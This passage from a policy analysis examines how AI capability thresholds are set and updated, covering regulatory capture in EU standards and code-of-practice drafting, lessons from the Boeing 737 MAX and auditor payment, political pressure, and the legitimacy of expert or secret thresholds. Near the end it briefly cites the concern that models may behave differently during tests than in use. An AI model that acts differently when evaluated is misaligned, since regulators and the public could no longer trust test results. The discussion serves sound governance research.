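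A simplified amendment procedure helps only with the parts of a rule it covers. Governments could quickly change the dates in the Montreal Protocol but not the list of chemicals. American presidents could quickly change the number of MTOPS, but replacing MTOPS as the measure took an international agreement. For AI, the test is likely to go out of date before the passing score does, so a power to change only the score would leave the harder problem of updating the test unsolved. The FRONTIER Act's power over its compute threshold is limited to changing the number, and can only raise it. The EU's power is broader, because the Commission can add benchmarks as well as change the number.

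The agency's burden of proof may matter most in whether thresholds keep up. The Clean Air Act lists 187 hazardous air pollutants and requires the EPA to set technology-based standards for their sources, without first proving that each pollutant is dangerous. The Act also requires the EPA to review those standards at least every eight years. OSHA has to prove a significant risk before it can set or change a limit, and no law requires it to review existing limits on a schedule.

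OSHA has also struggled to act quickly in emergencies. It can issue a temporary standard immediately if workers face "grave danger", and it did so nine times between 1971 and 1983, but courts blocked five of those standards at least in part. In one case, OSHA estimated that six months of a stricter asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the judges found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA then issued no emergency standards for decades. When it used the power again during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Supreme Court blocked its rule on vaccination and testing at large employers.

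The federal mine safety agency has an emergency power very similar to OSHA's. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged them in court. GAO notes that the mine agency oversees a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and faces a more lenient standard of review than OSHA. An AI regulator with evaluators inside a few companies would resemble the mine agency more than OSHA, which gives some reason for optimism about emergency orders. But the evidence that an AI model will cause a catastrophe would probably be more uncertain than OSHA's evidence about asbestos, so a demanding court could still block an order.

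A low burden of proof lets poorly supported changes through, as the computer threshold shows. The president could raise it based on a prediction that was wrong about nine companies out of ten, and no court would check it. If judges had been equally lenient with OSHA, hundreds of stricter limits would have survived, including one for aluminium welding fumes that no studies supported.

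## How could industry or government capture the threshold setter?

Regulatory capture, the steering of a public decision toward the interests of those it is meant to regulate, is harder to prove than the fact that an industry got what it wanted. American computer makers lobbied for higher export thresholds and got them, but officials would probably have raised the old threshold without any lobbying, because it had come to cover ordinary office computers.

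### Influence and capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A few firms each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while the cost falls on millions of people who barely notice it, so only the firms organise.

One of Stigler's examples was a threshold, the limit that American states put on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed for their freight. Stigler found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, which trucks couldn't yet do well. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, and road quality is a reason any honest regulator would accept.

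Some definitions of capture are broad. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites one by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. That definition would include a developer pointing out a bug in a government hacking test.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An investigator must first explain what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation, and "weak" if the regulation still does more good than harm.

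The first step is difficult for a capability threshold because nobody agrees on the right score. If a committee raised its threshold from 20% to 40% after developers complained, a critic alleging capture would have to show that 20% was better for the public. Most of the evidence about AI is of companies trying to influence rules, which is the last step.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and nine information management. These counts reflect what experts worried about in 2024, before most of the current laws existed, and don't measure how often companies succeeded. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a 2026 study that found 27 patterns of corporate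 capture in news articles about major AI events. News articles can only reveal influence that journalists notice, and few journalists may cover a dispute over a passing score.

### Seats on the standards committee

JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards, doesn't publish a list of its members. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people involved in it. They found 143:

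| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, and its search missed over a quarter of the more than 200 experts who the Commission said took part. The group saw no reason to expect bias in who was missing, but consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, so the search may have overstated the consultants' share.

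However, the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that, according to an internal survey from March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check the survey because the results are on a private platform. The total also depends on who counts as independent, since a self-employed consultant may have corporate clients. In January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

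Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to who has power in the committee. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join several of them. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. An officer in one national committee said that at most five people actually wrote the standards.

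This evidence shows that large companies have an opportunity to steer JTC 21, but they lost the best-documented dispute. An expert on the committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies pushed for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for the EU's rules on quality management. The expert said the standard's definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and the Commission eventually ruled the international standard unsuitable.

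The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), on an inquiry that ended on 25 November 2026, reports no maladministration and finds that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. This review offers some protection against capture, but it would protect a capability threshold only if the reviewers had their own view of what the threshold score should be.

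### Lobbying over the code of practice

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also investigated the drafting of the EU's code of practice, using interviews and leaked lobbying papers. They published *Coded for Privileged Access* in April 2025, before the code was final.

The groups found that AI developers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and participants said they never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand and vote on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

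The groups also compared drafts. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for assessment of the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional rather than mandatory for every company. The third draft made that change. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information.

This evidence comes closer to meeting the Carpenter–Moss test than a count of committee seats does. The lobbying papers show what the companies wanted, and the text then moved in that direction, but this doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the change. The chairs might have decided that discrimination didn't fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, or national governments might have wanted a lighter code for their own reasons.

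Neither change affected capability thresholds. One participant from a non-profit said that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less than they had resisted the copyright rules. The final code leaves each company to set its own thresholds. Showing that companies captured that decision would require evidence that the drafters had planned common thresholds and dropped them under pressure, and the two groups didn't report any.

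Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, make the more serious allegation that in the last weeks of drafting the Commission gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text and met them separately. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Their article is an opinion piece that gives no source for the claim, so it is weaker evidence than the leaked papers.

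They are more persuasive about why the companies had leverage. The code is voluntary, and some officials judged its success by how many big companies signed. A company could therefore ask for a weaker text in return for its signature. Nemitz and Oueslati replied that the Commission could adopt the code anyway and make it the official way to judge compliance. The Digital Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so companies could have more leverage in threatening not to sign when the code is next revised.

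### Information and access to models

A regulator may also come to depend on companies for facts. In one version of this, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture", well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of regulatory capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

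That result is reassuring about comments but is much weaker evidence about thresholds. A company can influence a threshold without well-sourced comments if officials can test its model only on the company's terms. The developer supplies the model and may know better than anyone which software and prompts produce its best performance. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would have CAISI develop its test methods together with the companies it measures. The institute also warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it".

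Defenders of industry participation usually argue that the people who understand AI models best work for AI companies. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for stricter conflict-of-interest rules in JTC 21, the European Commission answered that such rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise".

The reply has some merit, because a test can be flawed without industry influence. OpenAI's researchers, for example, showed how much the official ARC-AGI-3 harness had limited their model's performance. But a higher score also helped OpenAI commercially. Regulators need to hear from developers but can't rely on them to volunteer facts that would cost them money.

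### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows the risk of letting a company do its regulator's checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, delegates much of this work to a unit inside Boeing. At the time of the MAX accidents, the unit had about 1,500 members, all paid by Boeing, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward on the wing and could push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing therefore had a strong incentive to present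 MCAS as a minor change.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

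In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way and killed 157.

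Parts of this story fit the definition of capture. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work reported undue pressure. But the FAA was also deceived. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Congress had also repeatedly told the FAA to delegate more.

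Delegation also had a good record before the MAX. The FAA had relied on company employees for decades, and American airlines were extremely safe. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the members of Boeing's unit and to review new safety-critical features before delegating any of the work on them. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganised unit left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

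AI developers make a similar judgement about their own models, and lawmakers can't assume that every company will rule against itself as OpenAI did with Astra. The MCAS story also suggests requiring developers to report any change to a model that could affect an earlier finding, because a model that was below a threshold could cross it after further training.

### Who pays the auditor

Even independent auditors, who are supposed to solve this problem, may depend on AI companies for their income. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that AI companies pay the private regulators that oversee them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of those companies. Bullock expects auditors under Illinois's law, whom the AI companies will pay, to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest and funding could prevent this.

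Bond ratings offer evidence that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012) that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

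Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes how they randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system, which randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

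Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited also cut pollution.

This is unusually good evidence because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. It doesn't show how much each part of the system contributed, since the researchers introduced most of the parts together. Randomly assigning auditors would also help less in AI, where a handful of developers might share two or three qualified auditors. Repeat measurements would be easier to apply to AI. If an IVO reported that a model broke into a network in 15% of attempts, CAISI could rerun a sample of the tests, and an auditor who expected this would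 have less reason to distort the result.

### Pressure from the government

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture by the regulated industry is far from the only danger with a central AI regulator, because advanced AI threatens the status quo for so many people. Professions that fear automation, for example, might press for a threshold low enough to delay new models.

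Politicians have their own reasons to interfere. In 1971 President Nixon phoned the deputy attorney general, Richard Kleindienst, and ordered him to drop an antitrust appeal against the conglomerate ITT. Nixon relented after the attorney general warned him that officials might resign, and the government later settled the case.

Officials could easily use a capability threshold to favour particular companies because it applies to so few. Suppose they already know that one developer's model breaks into a test network in 22% of attempts and a rival's in 18%. A threshold of 20% covers only the first company, and a threshold of 25% covers neither. Officials could find a plausible technical reason for either number. Favouring a company would be harder if they had to set the threshold before seeing the results.

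Bullock writes that when the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, the affected company got no due process and much of the online commentary speculated about the administration's motives. The controls may have been justified, but outsiders can't easily tell a security decision from a grudge against the company without published reasons or a threshold set in advance.

Congress has traditionally protected some regulators from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Supreme Court upheld such limits for members of the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging the misconduct that the statute requires. That September the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered Trump v. Slaughter, and when it heard the case in December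 most justices seemed sympathetic to the president. Job protection would therefore be risky as the main safeguard for an AI threshold. The bills in Congress don't provide it, since they rely on the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

That arrangement also lets a president remove an official who has become too close to industry, but it gives officials little protection when the president wants to help a company.

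Foreign governments can also apply pressure. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the code of practice, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory it also pushed for a pause in applying the AI Act. Two months earlier, President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries that tax or fine American technology companies. A Commission that wanted to lower the compute threshold would have to consider the effect on trade, although Article 51 doesn't mention trade.

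### Which remedies work

Conflict-of-interest rules are the most familiar remedy, but evidence about the revolving door between regulators and industry is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), by deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. A long ban on joining AI companies might therefore remove some bias, but it would put off recruits whom CAISI already struggles to attract.

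A narrower rule would stop officials and committee members from working on tests of a company that pays them or in which they own shares. Someone has to enforce such a rule. The Commission asked the consultants who supported the drafting of the code to declare conflicts of interest, yet campaigners found that the lead firm, Wavestone, had received a partnership award from Microsoft while working on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaigners were taking the matter to the Ombudsman. The consultants mainly organised meetings and summarised comments, so the tie doesn't show that Microsoft changed the text.

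Balanced membership helps only if the extra members have time, money and votes. The EU gives the official consumer group in standardisation an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union group €366,000, but this has to cover every product from toys to AI. Neither group can vote on a standard. Groups like these can still gain influence by doing committee work. A small-business group, for example, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, where the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 took place. The Commission's power to reject a standard probably mattered more to the outcome of that dispute, which suggests giving a public body the final decision on any score.

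Published reasons are also a limited safeguard. The political scientist Love, whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it didn't change the binding text. An agency can respond to an objection without acting on it. But a written explanation gives a court something to review, and it lets researchers compare the final threshold with what each company asked for.

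In-house testing addresses the information problem more directly. AISI designed the Zero Energy network itself, so OpenAI didn't choose the network used to judge its models. AISI still needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models with their safeguards off. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the US government could acquire the model access, methods and staff to evaluate models on its own, and that working jointly with companies is a choice made for speed. A legal right of access would matter as much as the staff, because a regulator that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to avoid upsetting that company.

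## Is it legitimate for experts to decide how much danger is acceptable?

Even if an agency resisted every lobbyist and tested every model itself, people could still object that nobody elected its staff to decide how much danger the public should bear. How strong that objection is depends on what makes a public decision legitimate, that is, what gives people good reason to accept it even when they disagree with it.

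### Consent, procedure and results

Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, describes three grounds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part in politics and electing representatives. Throughput legitimacy comes from an open and accountable decision-making process. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the ideas of input and output legitimacy, which correspond to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people", and Schmidt added throughput.

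Suppose a law requires strong safeguards for any model that breaks into a test network in 20% of attempts. The threshold has input legitimacy if elected legislators voted for it. It has throughput legitimacy if an agency published the proposal, listened to objections and gave reasons. It has output legitimacy if it prevents serious attacks without keeping useful models off the market.

Even input legitimacy can be interpreted in more than one way. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, distinguishes government by the widest possible agreement from government by majority preference. If the threshold needed wide agreement, hospitals that expected to be targets could refuse to agree until it was lowered. Under majority rule, people who wanted better AI models could outvote those hospitals.

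Good results are a fragile basis for legitimacy. Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that average trust in the EU fell from 57% to 33% between 2007 and 2012, during the financial and euro crises. With AI thresholds, the public may also be unable to see the results. If a threshold allows a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one, compared with 99% if it allows a 0.1% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of which threshold had been in force.

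Good procedure can't fully make up for this. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) calls such procedure indispensable but no substitute for consent or results.

### The case for insulated experts

Majone's *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998) gives the best-known defence of expert bodies that voters can't remove. Elected politicians have little reason to support policies whose benefits come after the next election, and they can't stop their successors from reversing a policy, so their promises are hard to believe. A water company, for example, may refuse to build new pipes if it expects politicians to hold prices below cost once the pipes are built. An independent regulator makes the government's promises more credible.

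This argument applies well to AI. A new model brings revenue and prestige immediately, while a catastrophe might come years later or never. A government that had promised a strict threshold would be tempted to relax it just before a domestic company's big launch. An independent agency would find it easier to keep the promise, and developers could rely on the threshold when making plans. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* adds that unelected bodies can prevent abuses of power and protect minorities.

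Majone thinks expertise alone doesn't make an expert body legitimate. Elected politicians can delegate their powers but not their legitimacy, so it has to earn its own. It needs a narrow task and must give reasons that courts and the public can examine. If its decisions have serious effects outside that task, Majone thinks only elected politicians should resolve the resulting conflict of values.

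Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, accept insulating a policy from electoral politics when it makes some people better off and nobody worse off, but they note that many regulations create winners and losers. They place policies on a scale, with technical product standards and court rulings on property near the end where experts can reasonably decide alone. For policies further along, voters need to hear rival parties argue, because they form their preferences partly through such arguments. If a committee quietly settles on 20%, no party has a reason to campaign for 10%, and most voters may never learn that 10% was possible.

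Any capability threshold leaves someone worse off. If officials raise it from a 20% success rate to 40%, developers and their customers gain, but a hospital with old software faces more capable attackers. Follesdal and Hix's reply therefore defeats the case for letting experts alone choose the threshold. It is a much weaker objection to letting experts measure how often a model succeeds, because the hospital and the developer both need an accurate measurement.

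Majone later became more worried. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default*, he argues that the EU's unelected bodies had outgrown the limited tasks that once made them easy to justify. He considered the European Central Bank's legitimacy problem more manageable than the Commission's, because anyone can check the bank's main goal, stable prices, against inflation statistics. An AI agency told to keep risk "acceptable" would have no comparable measure of success.

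### Who should set the level of protection?

The democratic argument is that setting a threshold means accepting some danger to the public in exchange for benefits, so the public's representatives should set the terms. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) bases its version of this argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with estimating the risk.

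Starr also saw that societies judge the same number of deaths differently. Suppose one AI policy leads to 100 deaths a year in scattered incidents, and another creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. Both average 100 deaths a year. Some people would consider the disaster far worse because it could destroy a whole city. No test of an AI model can prove them right or wrong.

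Starr nevertheless recommended an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. If everyone in a country of 300 million faced that maximum risk, about 30,000 would die each year. Engineers can usefully propose such a limit, but with that many lives at stake, they shouldn't be the ones to adopt it.

The legislature could set the level of protection and leave the measurement to experts. EU judges endorsed a similar division in a case about antibiotics in animal feed. In 1998 the Council banned four of them, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, because it feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to humans. As *Precautionary Principle* explains, scientists could not fully establish the risk. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate danger from virginiamycin, and Pfizer sued.

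The Court of First Instance (2002) upheld the ban. It reasoned that scientific advisers have no democratic mandate, so political institutions must decide what level of risk is unacceptable. They may depart from expert advice if they give reasons and support them with evidence of comparable scientific quality.

The formal division between assessing risks and regulating them can fail in practice. *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* (2004) reports that committees whose formal role was only to assist with EU food rules were in fact in charge of both. AI testers could end up in the same position, because the number of attempts or the choice of software can determine whether a model passes. A legislature that wants to keep control has to specify more than a general goal.

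A legislature may not need to set the numerical limit on acceptable risk itself. In Britain, Parliament requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". After a long public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, the safety regulator published its own figures for tolerable risk in 1988 and invited comments. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the British nuclear industry now treats a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Inspectors still have to use their judgement in the hundredfold range between those limits, but everyone can see the limits and argue about them.

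Another answer is to let experts choose the threshold while politicians keep a veto. Majone thinks overriding an expert body should be neither too easy nor too difficult. His model is German merger control, where the economics minister can approve a merger that the Cartel Office has blocked, but must first get an opinion from another independent body. This makes overriding the Cartel Office obvious, and ministers rarely do it. An AI law could let a minister change a threshold only after publishing the agency's advice and the reasons for rejecting it.

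If a legislature can veto a threshold of 20% but doesn't, that is weaker evidence of consent than a vote to approve it, because its members may not have read the proposal.

Defenders of delegation can also point out that failing to act is a choice. Follesdal and Hix similarly argue that when the EU can't agree on new rules, the existing ones favour some political positions over others. When legislatures deadlock over AI, each company usually applies its own threshold. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk because public bodies haven't made them.

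An expert agency that publishes its reasons may therefore be less democratic than a parliamentary vote but more democratic than what exists now. Even specialists seem uneasy about leaving the decision to companies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. But a third party need not be elected, and specialists have no special authority to say who should govern them.

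### Rights and values in AI Act standards

The argument for standards in the EU relies on the same division between goals and measurement. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes a system in which the law sets the essential results and standards specify reproducible ways to show that a company has achieved them. Without standards, each company would have to devise its own way to show compliance.

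But the AI Act often leaves the required result open too. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but gives no figure. Such a program could be wrong about 3% of the majority, who make up four-fifths of applicants, and 13% of a minority who make up the rest. Its overall error rate would be 5%, so a standard that required 95% accuracy would allow it. Someone has to decide whether the gap between the two groups is acceptable, and that is a question about equal treatment.

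Scholars disagree about whether the committees will take on such questions. *It's complicated* (2025) predicts that experts and stakeholders will refine the Act's measures against discrimination while they write the standards, and that a standard may at times go beyond the Act. For example, if the Act required companies to check only a system's input data for bias, a standard might add checks on the system's decisions. That could protect applicants better, but a private committee would have extended the law.

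*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that European standard-setting typically avoids hard normative questions. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes this to doubts about the democratic legitimacy of standards bodies. As a result, rights and ethics end up in technical reports that impose no requirements. This restraint is understandable, but it doesn't return those questions to Parliament. If neither the law nor the standard addresses the gap between 3% and 13%, the company that sells the software decides.

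Codes of practice raise the same problem. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) groups the AI Office, when it develops codes, with the standards bodies because both turn abstract legal commands into detailed specifications. The current code gives detailed specifications for testing but lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that capability thresholds are poorly suited to fundamental rights in any case, because a model's performance may not reveal the harm. For example, a model can discriminate without becoming more capable.

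### When the threshold is secret

People can't consent to a threshold, or contest it, if they don't know what it is. The NSA's threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the process for applying it to be an intelligence function, not a public rulemaking. The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", so the definition will probably be written in secret too.

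The damage is limited while the scheme is voluntary, but Congress could copy the secrecy into a binding law. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers two tests that such a law would probably fail. The first is public reason, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, under which a decision is legitimate only if the people bound by it can understand and assess the reasons for it. The second is non-domination, a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit, which requires that nobody hold arbitrary power over others that they can't challenge. If the threshold is secret, an official could raise it to help a favoured company without outsiders noticing, and having that power is objectionable even if the official never uses it.

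The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks, because publishing them might teach people how to attack real networks. It is weaker for the passing score. A developer who knew the threshold was 20% might train a model to score 19%, though hidden tasks would make this harder. The case is weakest for the level of acceptable risk, because disclosing that officials will tolerate a 1% chance of a major attack would give voters important information without helping hackers.

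A government could show everything to legislators with security clearance. They could question officials and cut the officials' budget, but they couldn't explain the problem to voters. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that would anger Americans, but he couldn't say what it was. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of phone records, and Congress ended the programme two years later.

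Outside reviewers could do more for the public if they were free to publish. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation reads secret material and writes public reports. An AI reviewer could similarly report that the tests were sound but the threshold was too lenient, without revealing any tasks. Developers could be represented by people like Britain's special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who in some cases challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who can't see it. But special advocates generally can't discuss that evidence with the people they represent, and a developer's engineers would often be best able to spot a flaw in a test.

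Publishing a scale but keeping the test items secret would help the public most. Officials could announce which level of hacking ability triggers safeguards, and legislators could debate that level openly. Officials could also release old tasks once companies had fixed the flaws in them. Outsiders would still have to trust that the current tasks matched the scale, so this remedy works best with an outside reviewer who can check them.

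Rost thinks a more basic problem is that models may behave differently during tests. Even if the government published every task and score, the public might not know what the model could do outside the tests.

### People who can't vote there

Thresholds also affect people outside the jurisdiction that sets them. The EU's compute threshold imposes duties on American companies that sell models in Europe. If a company delays a model everywhere to meet those duties, customers in Ohio wait because of a decision by officials they have no say over. The company can at least sue in the EU courts or leave the European market.

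People abroad who face the danger have fewer options. If American officials decide that a model is below their threshold, someone could still use it to attack a hospital in Portugal. The patients can't vote in American elections or avoid the risk by refusing to use the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the Portuguese government can't do much to keep the model away from attackers.

Governments that answer only to their own voters can easily neglect voters in other countries. Majone describes how Ireland's budget plans reached the German parliament's finance committee in 2011 before the Irish parliament had seen them. German legislators had a constitutional duty to oversee the German money helping to rescue Ireland, but they fulfilled it at the expense of the Irish parliament's rights. Similarly, American legislators could receive classified test results for an AI model sold in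 Portugal while Portuguese legislators knew nothing about them.

Countries could share measurements and keep their own thresholds. If a model broke into a test network in 20% of attempts, a country with a threshold of 10% would require strong safeguards and one with a threshold of 40% wouldn't. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that tolerance for risk varies between countries, and this arrangement allows for that. Separate thresholds work for setting the terms of domestic sales, but they don't protect the stricter country from attackers in the laxer one.

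A common threshold could address that danger, but it raises the question in the title of Moravcsik's *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* Moravcsik defends the EU, as Follesdal and Hix summarise his argument, on the grounds that voters control it indirectly through their national governments. A similar defence could apply to an international agreement on AI thresholds if governments negotiated it, as they do with limits under the ozone treaty. People outside the United States have no such indirect control over the NSA's director.

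An international panel of experts would have less legitimacy than a negotiated agreement, even if governments nominated some of its members. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 drew on 96 experts and an advisory panel that governments and international organisations had nominated. Dobbe objects that the report lists the risks of AI without explaining how its contributors chose them. A panel that set thresholds would have to explain its choice of risks to people in every country the danger could reach, including countries whose governments have no AI testers to check the panel's work.
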